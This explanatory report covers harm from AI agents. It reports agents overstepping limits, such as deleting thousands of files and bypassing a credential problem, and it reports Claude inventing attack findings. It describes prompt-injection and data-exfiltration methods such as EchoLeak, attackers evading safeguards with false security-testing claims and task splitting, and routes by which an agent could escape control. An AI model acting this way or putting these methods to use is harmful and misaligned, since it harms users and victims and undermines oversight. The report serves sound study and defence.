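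TechRadar's *'I broke something'* retells a more technical slip that a developer described on Reddit in September 2026. He had told an agent to work on copies and leave the originals alone. The copy contained 614 special folders that pointed back to the originals, and when the agent cleaned out the copy, it followed them. In under two minutes it deleted 48,218 files it should have kept. The developer had no backup on another machine, and the agent had destroyed the local history that might have restored the files.

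Better models should make fewer slips of this kind, because following a pointer into the wrong folder is a plain error. The PocketOS case is more worrying in that respect. Its agent ran on Opus 4.6, which Crane, quoted in Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds*, called Anthropic's flagship model. The agent looked for a way around a credential problem when it could have reported the problem and stopped.

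### How outsiders hijack an agent

An outsider can also cause such damage on purpose by putting instructions in text the agent will read (prompt injection). This is possible because everything the agent reads goes into the same prompt as the user's request.

Conventional software can keep commands and data apart. If a customer types a database command into the name field of a well-built order form, the program stores it as a name. A model has no equivalent barrier. Developers train the model to give web pages and emails less authority than the user, but the model learns this as a tendency, so an attacker can keep looking for wording that the training didn't cover.

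A rule to ignore every instruction in a document wouldn't work either, because users often need agents to follow such instructions. A programmer may tell an agent to install a program according to its manual, or an office worker may ask it to do what a colleague's email requests. The agent has to judge which instructions serve the user's purpose, and a skilled attacker writes hidden instructions that appear to serve it.

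#### Private data, untrusted text and a way out

The programmer Simon Willison calls the most dangerous combination the "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to text that an outsider can write, and a way to send information out. An email assistant may well have all three. An attacker can then email it hidden instructions to send out the private data. This kind of theft fails if any of the three is missing. For example, an agent that reads strangers' emails but can't send anything out may still follow a hidden instruction, but the attacker learns nothing.

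In June 2025, the security firm Aim Security disclosed EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that shows how easily a product can end up with all three. Copilot answers questions using an employee's emails and company documents. An attacker could send the employee an email containing hidden instructions. When the employee later asked Copilot about something related, it would retrieve the email along with internal documents, and the instructions could make it put confidential information into the address of an image. The employee's browser would then send that information out when it tried to load the image.

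The employee didn't have to click on anything or even open the email. Copilot didn't need permission to send messages either, because displaying its answer was enough to leak the data. Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers and said no customers were affected, so EchoLeak shows that the method works but doesn't show that anyone used it to steal data.

An attacker needs less to destroy data than to steal it. An agent that reads hostile text and has permission to delete files can do harm even if it has no access to private data and no way to send data out. A similar attack targeted Amazon Q Developer, another coding assistant. McLaughlin reports in *AWS Took its Time Disclosing Security Flaw in AI Coding Tool* that a hacker uploaded malicious code to the product that instructed it to delete data from customers' computers. The hostile instructions came with the product itself, not through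 prompt injection in something the assistant read, so a filter on web pages and emails wouldn't have caught them.

#### How often injection works

The largest public test from that period was a competition in spring 2025, which Zou, Lin and colleagues (2025) describe in *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment*. In 44 realistic scenarios, contestants tried to make 22 agents break their rules, for example by revealing private data or making improper payments. Contestants made some attacks directly, as the agent's user, and hid others in material the agent read. More than 60,000 of their 1.8 million attempts succeeded.

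That is about one success in 30 attempts. If attempts were independent, an attacker would have a 29% chance of at least one success in ten attempts and about a 97% chance in 100. The competition's average isn't a rate for ordinary use, since contestants wanted to win prizes and could learn from each failure. The researchers also collected strong attacks into a benchmark and ran it on 19 models. Nearly all the agents broke most of the rules tested within 10 to 100 attempts, and attacks that worked on one model often worked on others. More capable models weren't much more resistant.

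Later models resisted attacks better but were still vulnerable. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, it reported results on a set of strong attacks from Gray Swan, the company that had run the competition. Attackers succeeded about 5% of the time with one attempt, about a third of the time with ten, and 63% of the time with 100. If every attempt had an independent 5% chance of success, at least one in 100 would have succeeded about 99% of the time. The 5% rate is evidently an average across some attacks that the model resisted almost completely and others that it hardly resisted at all.

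The relevant figure depends on the attacker. Someone who emails 1,000 strangers' assistants once each would hijack about 50 at a 5% success rate. An attacker who wants one particular company's documents can keep trying, so the rate after many attempts is more relevant. Even a model that resists hostile instructions well may go beyond its task on its own. Trajectory Labs says that the agents that probed Epoch AI's website ran on Gemini 4 Argon, which thezvi judged relatively good at resisting prompt injection, and that no outsider had hijacked them.

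### What limits the damage

The outcome of most of the accidents depended on backups. Baude had copies in Dropbox, and PocketOS had copies that its agent couldn't destroy, but the developer on Reddit had no backup outside the machine. A backup gives little protection if the agent can delete it with the same credential as the original. Backups also don't prevent data theft, so an email assistant needs a different defence.

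Narrow permissions help against both accidents and hijacking. After Lemkin's case, Replit began giving each app separate test and live databases and keeping its agent in the test one by default. A token that could only manage web domains would have prevented the PocketOS deletion, whatever the agent tried. For an assistant that reads strangers' emails, the most valuable restriction is probably on where it can send information. These limits make agents less convenient to use, which is presumably why so many people grant more access than a task needs.

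Confirmation steps work only if they are rare enough for people to take seriously. Crane wants destructive actions to require a confirmation that an agent can't complete itself, such as a text message to the owner. Paul Cragg advises asking only about irreversible actions, which would cut the requests in a 200-action task from 200 to about two, at the average rate in Anthropic's sample. But those actions can be hard to identify in advance. Neither Crane nor his agent knew that the deletion would reach the live database.

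A delay avoids part of that difficulty because nobody has to recognise the dangerous action in advance. Railway's 48-hour wait gives a person time to notice that something has disappeared, and it causes little inconvenience when the deletion was intended. Hosting companies can add such delays to their own systems without changing any model. A delay on outgoing email would also help, though customers would tolerate only a much shorter one.

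### What the public cases leave out

Most accidents become public because someone chose to describe them, and dramatic stories spread best. Crane's first post described a total loss and had 6.8 million views within a few days, although he reported the recovery the day after posting. Baude's and Lemkin's agents also overstated the losses. Early reports therefore tend to exaggerate permanent damage. In October 2026, Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release* described months of lost work on a finished season, but one early report is not enough to tell whether the loss was permanent.

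The public cases are almost certainly an undercount, however, because companies that restore their data quickly have little reason to report the loss, and those that can't may not want their customers to know the cause. Cyera's *Agent-Inflicted Damage* counts 188 cases in which agents caused damage with no attacker involved. Cyera sells data security, so it benefits from a large total, but even an accurate count wouldn't give a rate without the number of sessions in which nothing went wrong.

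Developers could estimate how often agents destroy data that somebody needed. Anthropic's later study of Claude Code covered about 400,000 sessions, so if this happened in one session in 100,000, the study would include about four cases. Anthropic's autonomy study measured how risky actions looked, not what happened afterwards. A follow-up would have to ask users or look for signs of repair, such as an agent restoring files it had just deleted.

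Hijacking is even harder to count from reports. People notice a missing database within hours, but they may not notice that an assistant has sent a copy of a document to a stranger, because the original is still in place and the assistant may also have answered their question correctly. Public cases therefore probably understate theft much more than destruction.

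## Reports on attackers who use agents

An agent's tendency to go beyond its task matters much less when a criminal or a spy directs it, because the task itself is harmful. The attacker decides whether to attempt something, and the agent affects how many attempts the attacker can make and how many succeed. The evidence comes mainly from threat reports, in which AI developers, security companies and government agencies describe misuse they have detected.

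These reports mix three practices. Some attackers have a model write *malware*, or harmful software, which then runs like any other program. An *AI-assisted operator* is a person who carries out an attack and asks a model for help. In an *agent-run campaign*, agents carry out most of the attack while people choose the targets and approve the main steps.

Attackers seem to use AI most often to write malware and similar tools. Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026) covers 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for harmful cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. About 560 of them (67.3%) had used AI to build attack tools. The figure partly reflects what Anthropic's filters are good at detecting, since a request for malware is easier to spot than one harmless-looking step in a long attack.

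### Extortion with a coding agent

Anthropic gives groups that misuse its models a GTG number. Its *Threat Intelligence Report* (August 2025) disclosed GTG-2002, a criminal who used Claude Code to steal data and threaten to publish it. The campaign may have affected at least 17 organisations within a month, including government bodies, healthcare providers, emergency services and religious institutions.

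The criminal gave Claude Code a file of standing instructions, with a list of preferred methods and a false claim to be an authorised security tester. The agent scanned thousands of remote-access systems for weaknesses, collected credentials inside the victims' networks and copied out their records. It rewrote its tools when antivirus software recognised them. It then studied the stolen financial data to work out how much to demand, and drafted a ransom note for each victim asking for between $75,000 and $500,000 in Bitcoin. Anthropic doesn't say whether anybody paid.

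Anthropic later wrote that people were still very much involved in directing this operation, so it falls between an attack by a person using AI and a campaign run by agents.

### The GTG-1002 espionage campaign

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected a campaign with much less human involvement. Its report *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group, GTG-1002. The group attacked about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and broke into a handful.

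The attackers built software that divided each attack into small technical jobs and handed them to several copies of Claude. Each job looked legitimate by itself. They also told Claude that they worked for real security companies and that it was helping to test defences.

| Stage | What Claude did | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing targets | Very little | Named the targets and talked Claude into taking part |
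| Reconnaissance | Mapped the systems of several targets at once | Gave general direction |
| Finding a way in | Found vulnerabilities, then wrote and tested exploits | Reviewed the findings and approved the attack |
| Moving through the network | Collected credentials and tested where they worked | Approved access to especially sensitive systems |
| Taking data | Searched databases and sorted the contents by intelligence value | Approved what to take |
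| Keeping records | Wrote up the attack so that other operators could continue it | Nothing reported |

Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work, and that people made perhaps four to six critical decisions per campaign. In one sequence, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a flaw, and a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing the results, which is 1% to 14% of the total time.

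The campaign needed people more than the time they spent on it suggests. Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes invented them. It claimed to have obtained credentials that didn't work, and presented public information as an important discovery. An agent can do 90% of the work and still achieve little if nobody checks which of its findings are real. The attackers had to check everything, which Anthropic calls an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

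#### Critics of the report

Many security researchers thought Anthropic had exaggerated the importance of the case. Kevin Beaumont, a British researcher quoted in CyberScoop's *China's 'autonomous' AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*, objected that the report contained no indicators of compromise, the technical traces that let other organisations check whether the same attacker has been in their systems. He added that the techniques were all off the shelf and already detectable. Jen Easterly, a former head of the American cyber defence agency CISA, credited Anthropic for disclosing the attack but wanted to know which tasks AI had really speeded up and how often people had stepped in.

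Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, replied that the company had shared the indicators privately with technology firms and research labs. He conceded to CyberScoop that people had built the attack software, which was the hardest part, and said this was why Anthropic hadn't called the campaign fully automatic. The 80% to 90% estimate covers only the tactical work done with that software. Klein thought the campaign would otherwise have needed a team of about ten.

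Dan Tentler of the security company Phobos Group refused to believe that attackers could get so much more out of these models than everyone else. Ars Technica's *Researchers question Anthropic claim that AI-assisted attack was 90% autonomous* (2025) also cast doubt on the automation's usefulness, since so few of the attacks succeeded.

A low success rate matters less when attempts are cheap. Suppose a break-in earns a criminal $10,000 and one attempt in ten works, so an attempt earns $1,000 on average. If each attempt takes $2,000 of skilled labour, the criminal loses money. If an agent cuts the cost to $200, the attacks are profitable even when only one in 40 succeeds. A spy agency doesn't measure its returns in dollars, but its skilled staff are limited too.

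The complaint about missing evidence is harder to answer. Outsiders can't check the 80% to 90% figure, and a day after publishing its summary, Anthropic corrected it from thousands of requests per second to thousands of requests, often several per second. The percentage is best read as a rough estimate from an interested party. The broader claim, that agents carried out most steps of real intrusions, has become more credible because other organisations have since reported similar attacks.

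### The record in 2026

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published in September, describes operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Five of them show how varied the attackers had become:

| Group | Who ran it | What the agents did | Reported result |
|---|---|---|---|
| GTG-20006 | Russian-speaking spies | Rebuilt the group's malware whenever a security product recognised it | More than 20 organisations targeted; over 300,000 identity records taken from one agency |
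| GTG-50014 | Suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a data-theft collective | Did nearly all the work in one affiliate's theft of login tokens | Tokens for over 40 corporate cloud accounts in about 34 hours |
| GTG-10007 | Chinese-speaking operators, two of them undergraduates | Searched security products for unknown flaws, even while the operators were away | About 50 organisations targeted; break-ins at an education company and a retailer |
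| GTG-50020 | A Russian-speaking criminal | Repeated one successful attack against other AI companies | About 30 companies attacked in roughly four days |
| GTG-50029 | One French-speaking activist | Divided reconnaissance and code review among sub-agents | Access to at least 14 of 42 targets |

People still chose the targets, reviewed the results and decided how to make money from them. Anthropic warns against treating autonomy as a measure of harm, because a person directed every step in several of the most serious break-ins. Autonomy mainly lets the same people attack more often and at lower cost.

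Google's threat analysts found a similar progression. In May 2026, Google's *Read our new report on AI-powered threats and our latest defenses* announced the first zero-day exploit that the company believes an attacker developed with AI. The exploit bypassed the second login check in a popular administration tool. The criminals planned to use it widely, but SiliconANGLE's *Google says criminals used AI to build a working zero-day exploit* (2026) reports that their own errors probably interfered. Nothing in the account suggests that agents would have run the attack itself.

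Help Net Security's *Threat actors are giving AI agents a bigger role in cyberattacks* (2026) describes a case from the second quarter in which agents played a larger part. An attacker broke into an organisation's cloud systems and used them as a base for agents that stole thousands of other people's credentials. Planning, building and carrying out the operation took less than six hours.

In that September report, Google said it hadn't yet seen attackers use a fully autonomous pipeline against real targets. Anthropic's report from the same month describes GTG-50020's agents testing and exploiting live web applications without supervision. The difference may lie only in what each company counts as full autonomy, because GTG-50020's operator had chosen the target.

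Two months later, Google reported exploit_agent, the system that turned security updates into attacks without human help. According to Help Net Security's *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (2026), it was connected to several AI models, and its victims seem to have been mainly French media, entertainment and education websites. A comment in its settings labelled it a "pilot". Its server held stolen data, but the agents may not have obtained it, since the server also contained scripts for guessing passwords. The case is good evidence that somebody ran such a system against real websites, but weaker evidence of how well it worked.

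In June, the cyber agencies of the Five Eyes (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) warned that AI was increasing the speed, scale and sophistication of threats. On 13 November, the FBI warned about ARTEX, a free agent framework made for authorised security testing. Attackers had been using it since at least August against organisations in finance, government, technology and other sectors.

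### What an agent changes for an attacker

#### More targets at once

The cases best support the claim that agents let one attacker work on more victims at once. One activist pursued 42 organisations, and GTG-50020 attacked about 30 companies in four days. Automatic scanners have long been able to test thousands of systems for a known weakness, but once an attacker was inside, a person had to learn how that network worked and find the valuable data. Agents now do this for several victims in parallel.

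A ShinyHunters affiliate took data from about 200 organisations by breaking into one software company that served them all. A shared supplier multiplies the damage however the attacker gets in, so a large number of victims is not always due to AI.

#### Less skill

The FBI says ARTEX lets people with minimal technical expertise run complex operations against many targets, according to ETV Bharat's *Google Finds Hackers Using AI Agents To Launch Attacks* (2026). Anthropic similarly writes that attackers no longer need to be sophisticated to carry out sophisticated attacks. Its best evidence is that the operators in some data thefts often may not have understood the networks they were stealing from, and left the details to the agent.

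Other details suggest that the attackers' own skill still mattered. One of the students in GTG-10007 had interned at a security company and was interviewing for a job in offensive hacking. The activist's campaign used a custom-built scanner and a previously undocumented flaw. Claude helped develop the exploit, but outsiders don't know how much the activist could have done alone. GTG-1002 needed skilled people to build its software. The cases clearly show that a few people can now do the work of many, but estimates of how far a beginner can get still rest mostly on inference. A trial that gave beginners the same hacking task with and without an agent would measure this directly.

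Anthropic concluded from 832 accounts it had banned that high-risk attackers now stand out more for how they organise AI systems than for their technical ability. Free frameworks reduce that advantage, because anyone can download software that an expert has built.

#### Faster use of published flaws

NTN24's *Google lanza preocupante advertencia sobre la IA en manos de ciberdelincuentes* reports Google's explanation of why models are especially good at exploiting flaws that an update has already fixed. The models can work from a small set of material, such as the old and new code and the release notes, while finding a zero-day requires a much wider search.

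Agents such as exploit_agent make this faster in principle, and some signs of it have appeared in practice. IT-Administrator's *Google warnt* describes a campaign against hundreds of organisations that began four days after two flaws in PaperCut, a print-management program, were disclosed. The security company GreyNoise thought the attackers had probably used a language model, but this is far from certain.

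Google's monthly figures show that the numbers of published vulnerabilities and of exploits both nearly doubled between January and August 2026. The number of exploits per vulnerability therefore stayed about the same, so the rise in exploits could simply mean that people were finding more flaws. Many exploits also don't work. After fixes for two flaws in the programming language PHP came out in October, hundreds of useless exploits appeared online, and defenders had to spend time checking them.

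Most of these attacks still rely on stolen passwords and unpatched systems. John Hultquist, chief analyst of Google's threat group, says in Hindustan Times' *Threat actors using AI to mount cyberattacks, often without human help* that attackers mostly aren't using groundbreaking methods. Installing updates and protecting credentials should therefore still stop many attacks, provided defenders act sooner than they used to.

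### Why access matters as much as ability

Even the most capable model may add little to crime if its developer keeps criminals from using it. Developers do this by putting cyber safeguards on models that anyone can use and by releasing some models only to organisations they have approved.

Restricted release has had some success. GTG-50020 tried more than a dozen ways of reaching an unreleased Claude model, and all of them failed. Anthropic also found no malicious cyber activity on its Fable and Mythos models during the period its September report covers. The safeguards may have worked, or Anthropic may not have detected the people who got round them.

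Safeguards on widely available models are easier to evade. GTG-2002 and GTG-1002 both evaded them by falsely claiming to be doing security testing. A filter that blocked every such request would also block real testers. Hugging Face ran into this problem when commercial models refused to examine the logs of the attack on the company.

Attackers also steal access to paid models. The French-speaking activist ran a month-long campaign entirely on other people's API keys, the credentials that let a program use such a model. A thief with a stolen key doesn't pay for the model, and the activity looks like the key owner's. Underground shops resell this access for 10 cents to $25 per million tokens, according to IT-Administrator. At those prices, the 50 million tokens that AISI allowed in its larger tests of hacking ability would cost $5 to $1,250.

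#### How far behind the downloadable models are

The surest way to avoid a developer's controls is to use a downloadable, or open-weight, model, because the developer can't monitor its use, ban users or withdraw it. In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated that two of the best open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, trailed the leading closed models by four to seven months on cyber tasks. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025.

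AISI measured the lag by finding which older closed model each open model matched. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier, and V4-Pro matched Opus 4.5, released five months before V4-Pro. On The Last Ones, the 32-step simulated attack, GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. V4-Pro did worse there than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and wasn't a leading model for hacking. V4-Pro's lag on long attacks was therefore more than seven months, so the headline range fits GLM-5.2 better.

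The models' safeguards had little effect. V4-Pro occasionally refused a task, but AISI got past these refusals by asking again. At advertised prices, a full-length run on the range cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, compared with $46 and $1.19 with the open models GLM-5.2 and V4-Pro, respectively.

Uren (2026) argues in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* that such progress undermines the case for restricting the strongest models. If the lag had stayed at four to seven months, a downloadable model matching Mythos Preview, which AISI tested in April, would have arrived between August and November. But AISI warns that its estimate doesn't predict whether open models will repeat that jump. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July, did better than GLM-5.2 in a joint British and American test, but Aspen Digital reports that it was still significantly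 behind the newest closed models. Restriction gives defenders some months to find and fix flaws, which is useful even if the lead is temporary, though how useful depends on how many system owners use the time.

### What threat reports miss

A developer can see only what people do with its own models, so Anthropic knew what GTG-1002 did with Claude but not what the group did with other tools. No developer has records of an attacker who runs a downloaded model on his own computers. Investigators can study the victim's systems afterwards, as Google's Mandiant unit does, but they may not be able to tell from the traces whether an agent or a person issued the commands. The skill shown in an attack used to be a clue to who was behind it, but Anthropic says it no longer is.

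The campaigns that are discovered may also be the careless ones. Google found exploit_agent on a server that its operator had left open to the internet, and a ShinyHunters affiliate exposed the address of one of his own machines. Google says that current agent frameworks sacrifice stealth for speed, but it would see the same pattern if it were missing stealthier groups. Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, found it odd that a Chinese state group would use a closely watched American model, and suggested to CyberScoop that GTG-1002 wanted people to notice. The group may also have chosen Claude simply because it was the better tool.

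The choice of cases can also exaggerate the danger. Anthropic says that it picked the most notable and novel cases and that they aren't typical misuse. Anthropic and Google also sell AI for defence and use their reports to recommend it. In its September report, Anthropic tries to judge how much AI added to attackers' speed, scale and depth, but that requires estimating what the same people would have done without AI, which investigators can't observe.

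The largest gap in the reports is that they count organisations, records and ransom demands, but rarely what victims lost. GTG-50020 asked for between $1.5 million and $2.5 million for one set of stolen data, which shows only what the criminal hoped to get. The clearest loss figures are for stolen AI access, because the victim receives a bill. Help Net Security reports fraudulent charges of more than $100,000 in a day, and $1 million in the worst cases. Nobody has put a comparable figure on the activist's theft of about 140,000 records, which included people's political opinions, from a political campaign platform.

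## Risk models and expert judgement on large-scale harm

Victims seldom publish what an attack cost them, and tests of hacking ability end once the agent reaches its goal. Researchers therefore have to estimate how much extra damage a more capable AI model would cause. The most detailed public attempt is *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025), from SaferAI, a group that works on AI risk management. It models nine kinds of cyberattack and estimates how the yearly losses from each would change as attackers' AI improved.

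### How the risk models work

Each risk model applies the expected-harm product to one kind of attacker:

*expected yearly loss = attackers × attacks per attacker per year × chance of success × damage per successful attack*

The researchers fill in this formula in six steps, which a companion paper, *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), describes in full:

1. Scenarios. They combine types of attacker, target and method, then drop combinations that are unrealistic, rare or nearly identical, and those where they expect AI to make little difference. The remaining nine range from an amateur who redirects invoices to a leading state spy agency.
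2. Stages. They divide the attack using MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of 14 aims an intruder may pursue, such as getting in or moving to other machines. A stage counts only if failing at it would end the attack.
3. Losses without AI. Incident statistics and case studies supply the starting values, and a security expert reviews them.
4. Benchmarks. The researchers considered about two dozen and kept two. Cybench has 40 capture-the-flag challenges, and BountyBench has 40 real vulnerabilities from programmes that pay people to report flaws.
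5. Expert estimates. For each stage, experts estimate how likely attackers are to succeed if their AI can solve benchmark tasks up to a given difficulty. They also estimate the number of attackers, the number of attacks and the damage.
6. Simulation. A computer picks one expert at random, draws a value for every factor from the range that expert gave, and multiplies the values. Many repetitions show how widely the total varies.

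The estimates for the stages are conditional probabilities:

*P(stage i succeeds | stage i − 1 succeeded, AI reaches level B on the benchmark)*

Multiplying the probabilities of success at each stage gives the chance that the whole attack works. The method assumes that each stage either succeeds or fails completely, but in a real attack, an intruder may get in clumsily and leave traces that help the defenders two stages later.

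### Ransomware against a small company

The team asked human experts about only one scenario, in which a gang holds a small company's data to ransom. The gang has about ten members and $1 million to spend. It breaks in through a flaw in a public web application, copies the company's data, encrypts the originals and typically seeks about $100,000. The company has 75 to 250 employees and yearly revenue of $10 million to $50 million.

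Nine of the 43 security experts the team approached took part. Each expert had to make 50 estimates, one for each of ten factors at each of five levels of AI ability. Each estimate included a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and the expert's confidence that the truth lay between them. The experts then discussed their reasons and revised their figures.

Some invented numbers show how such estimates combine:

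| Factor | Without AI | With AI | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gangs | 50 | 60 | 1.2 times |
| Attacks per gang per year | 20 | 30 | 1.5 times |
| Chance of success | 5% | 8% | 1.6 times |
| Damage per success | $200,000 | $250,000 | 1.25 times |
| Expected yearly loss | $10 million | $36 million | 3.6 times |

The expected loss more than triples, although no single factor doubles. The researchers calculate each factor's contribution by comparing the logarithms of the increases, because logarithms turn multiplication into addition. In this example, the chance of success accounts for 37% of the rise (ln 1.6 / ln 3.6) and the number of gangs for 14%.

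The real experts disagreed most about quantities, such as the number of gangs and the amount of damage, and they disagreed more as the benchmark tasks got harder. The average simulated loss was higher than the middle half of the results because a minority of very high values pulled it up. For example, if eight experts expected losses to double and a ninth expected a fiftyfold rise, the average would be a 7.3-fold rise, which none of them predicted.

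Some of the nine experts may have been overconfident. Experts who disagree with the rest of the group have some reason to be less certain, but the correlation between an expert's distance from the group and the width of their range averaged only 0.38. One expert estimated that a factor would be a third of its value without AI, apparently because they had overlooked the starting figure.

For the other eight scenarios, the team used Claude Sonnet 4.5 instead of human experts, having it play five security specialists with different backgrounds. In the ransomware scenario, which both groups assessed, the model's probabilities were on average within 6% of the human experts', but its quantities were up to 70% lower. When the estimates were multiplied together, the two results for the rise in total losses could differ by more than a factor of ten.

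### What the estimates depend on

With the best AI of October 2025, estimated losses rose in seven of the nine scenarios, with the largest proportional rise in amateur phishing. The phishing result depends heavily on judgement, because neither benchmark tests whether an AI model can write a convincing email. Even where the benchmarks are relevant, no data link a score to success in a real attack. Trials with and without AI could provide such data for small criminal gangs, but hardly for state spies.

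Estimated losses fell in two scenarios, state espionage and ransomware against large companies, partly because the simulated experts thought that current AI would sometimes mislead skilled attackers or slow them down. The estimates also fell because they used a narrower range of losses, which left out rare, very expensive attacks. For example, if an attack usually costs $1 million but one in ten costs $20 million, the average is $2.9 million. Replacing those figures with a narrow range around $1 million cuts the average by almost two-thirds, even if AI has changed nothing.

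The number of attacks per attacker was not the main cause of change in any of the nine scenarios. The simulated experts thought that the risk of arrest and a lack of infrastructure would hold attackers back. The campaigns of 2026, in which single attackers pursued dozens of organisations, suggest that this view was too cautious. The team published its reasoning for each factor, so others can correct such an estimate without rebuilding the whole risk model.

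The benchmarks are also outdated. The team's upper estimate assumes an AI that can reliably solve every task in both, which was hypothetical in October 2025. In Axios' *Future of Cybersecurity*, security executive Slater says his company's agents surpassed every public hacking benchmark within four weeks, with extra training and human expertise. Once an AI can solve every task, further progress no longer changes the risk model's estimate, though it may well change the actual losses.

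Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact figures to make decisions, which seems right. The risk models are more useful for finding out which assumption two experts disagree about.

### Large losses and catastrophes

Losses can rise several-fold and still fall far short of a catastrophe. In one SaferAI scenario, state hackers attack a regional electricity company with about 500,000 customers. Tens of thousands of customers lose power for hours or days, which also affects hospitals and telephone networks, but the outage stays local.

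The risk models provide little information about much worse harm. Murray and colleagues expect damage per attack to have a fat tail, meaning rare, enormous losses make up a large part of the average, and they acknowledge that experts find such losses hard to estimate. For example, a $100 billion disaster adds $100 million to expected annual losses if it has a 0.1% chance of happening each year, and $1 billion if the chance is 1%. A few decades of records wouldn't be enough to reliably tell which chance is right. The method also leaves out completely new kinds of attack.

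### Developers' danger thresholds

AI developers use a simpler model of how ability leads to harm. They describe a level of ability at which severe harm becomes a serious possibility, test whether a new model has reached it, and add safeguards if it has. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two such levels for hacking:

| Level | What the model can do |
|---|---|
| High | Remove existing bottlenecks to larger cyber operations, either by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets or by automating the search for useful vulnerabilities and their exploitation |
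| Critical | Find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems and build working exploits for them, with no person involved, or plan and carry out novel attacks on hardened targets when given only a broad goal |

OpenAI first treated a model as High for cyber capability in February 2026. On 7 August, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it couldn't rule out the Critical level for GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September, confirmed that Astra was the first model to reach that level.

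Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can build exploits from known flaws. Because Astra might have seen some of the answers in training, OpenAI built a new test from 20 serious, more recently disclosed flaws. Astra did far better on these than GPT-5.6 Sol, and it found and used two zero-days while doing so. In expert-led tests, it also took over a computer through a hardened browser and gained administrator access from an ordinary account on a hardened operating system.

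The definition requires exploits in "many" critical systems, but OpenAI describes successes against only a few, so its experts had to judge whether Astra could repeat them elsewhere. AISI's later results on Zero Energy are closer to the second condition because Astra was given only an objective, though the network was small and simulated.

thezvi quotes Google's wording for Gemini 4 Argon, which is more cautious. Google couldn't rule out that Argon without safeguards was approaching Cyber Uplift Level 1, its critical level for models that could give significant help to people planning high-impact cyberattacks. This doesn't mean that Google found Argon to be as dangerous as Astra, because the companies define their levels differently and Google left open whether Argon had reached its level at all.

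*Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, explains why such levels are hard to set. New vulnerabilities keep appearing while others get fixed, and an ability that seems advanced today may become ordinary defensive practice. thezvi notes that developers increasingly run many tests and then make an overall judgement. He thinks this works in a company with a strong safety culture and fails completely in one that only wants to look safe.

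#### Ability and access

A threshold describes what a model can do. It leaves out most of the factors in SaferAI's formula, such as how many attackers will use the model and what their victims will lose. But OpenAI's decision to release Astra depended on whether attackers could get the model to help them, a factor that SaferAI's risk models leave out. Murray and colleagues assumed that attackers could, and suggested adding a probability of access as safeguards improve.

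OpenAI reports that in tests with requests designed to get round its safeguards, Astra refused 91.5%, compared with 59% for Sol. The share that got through fell from 41% to 8.5%, almost a fivefold drop. If each request had an independent 8.5% chance of getting through, an attacker would still have a 59% chance of at least one success in ten tries. OpenAI also uses filters and monitors accounts, so an attacker who gets past the refusals may still fail. It hasn't published how often determined attackers succeed overall.

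### The balance between attack and defence

Defenders can use the same abilities to find and fix flaws first. SaferAI's risk models leave this out too, because the team expects attackers to adopt AI before defenders do. OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience* points out that attackers and defenders often rely on the same knowledge, and that defenders are often outnumbered and short of resources.

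Developers have tried to give defenders a head start. Anthropic began Project Glasswing, a programme to secure critical software, because of Mythos Preview. Google gave trusted defenders a version of Argon without cyber safeguards before Argon's general release, according to Help Net Security's *Google says Gemini 4 Argon can find and patch critical software flaws* (2026). Google reports that Argon found a critical flaw in healthcare software used by hospitals worldwide that earlier leading models had missed. The flaw exposed personal information, and Google didn't say whether anyone had fixed it.

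A fix protects a hospital only after the hospital installs it, and attackers can study the update in the meantime. Suppose half of all owners install an update within 30 days, and half of the rest in the next 30. If attackers take 30 days to build an exploit, 50% of systems are still vulnerable when the attacks begin. If AI cuts the time to four days, 91% of systems are still vulnerable. Finding many flaws at once may therefore increase the danger at first to owners who are slow to update, even if it makes the software safer later.

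Defenders can also remove whole types of flaw. Google's agents are rewriting more than 800,000 lines of one operating system's core in Rust, a programming language designed to prevent memory errors, which attackers often exploit. People are still reviewing and testing the new code. Such work could give defenders a lasting advantage, but it will be little help to a water company with 20-year-old equipment whose manufacturer no longer exists.

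The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says it is uncertain whether attackers or defenders will benefit more. The outcome will probably differ between organisations. Large software companies can use the best AI models on their own code and install fixes quickly, while many hospitals and small public agencies have to wait for a supplier's fix and then find time to interrupt their services to install it.

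### From an intrusion to loss of control

Loss of control means AI systems operate outside anyone's control and nobody has a clear way to regain it. Hacking could lead to this if an agent broke into computers, took enough computing power to run on, started copies of itself, and kept them running when people tried to shut them down.

Agents have already broken into other organisations' computers. Running a leading AI model on those computers is harder, because it needs servers with specialised chips that most companies don't have. An agent could copy only its harness, the software that connects the model to its tools, to a stolen machine and use stolen keys to reach the model, but the developer could then cut it off. To keep running after that, the agent would need the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, on hardware the developer doesn't control. An agent that runs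 on a downloadable model wouldn't have to steal the weights, but its model would probably be less capable than the best closed ones.

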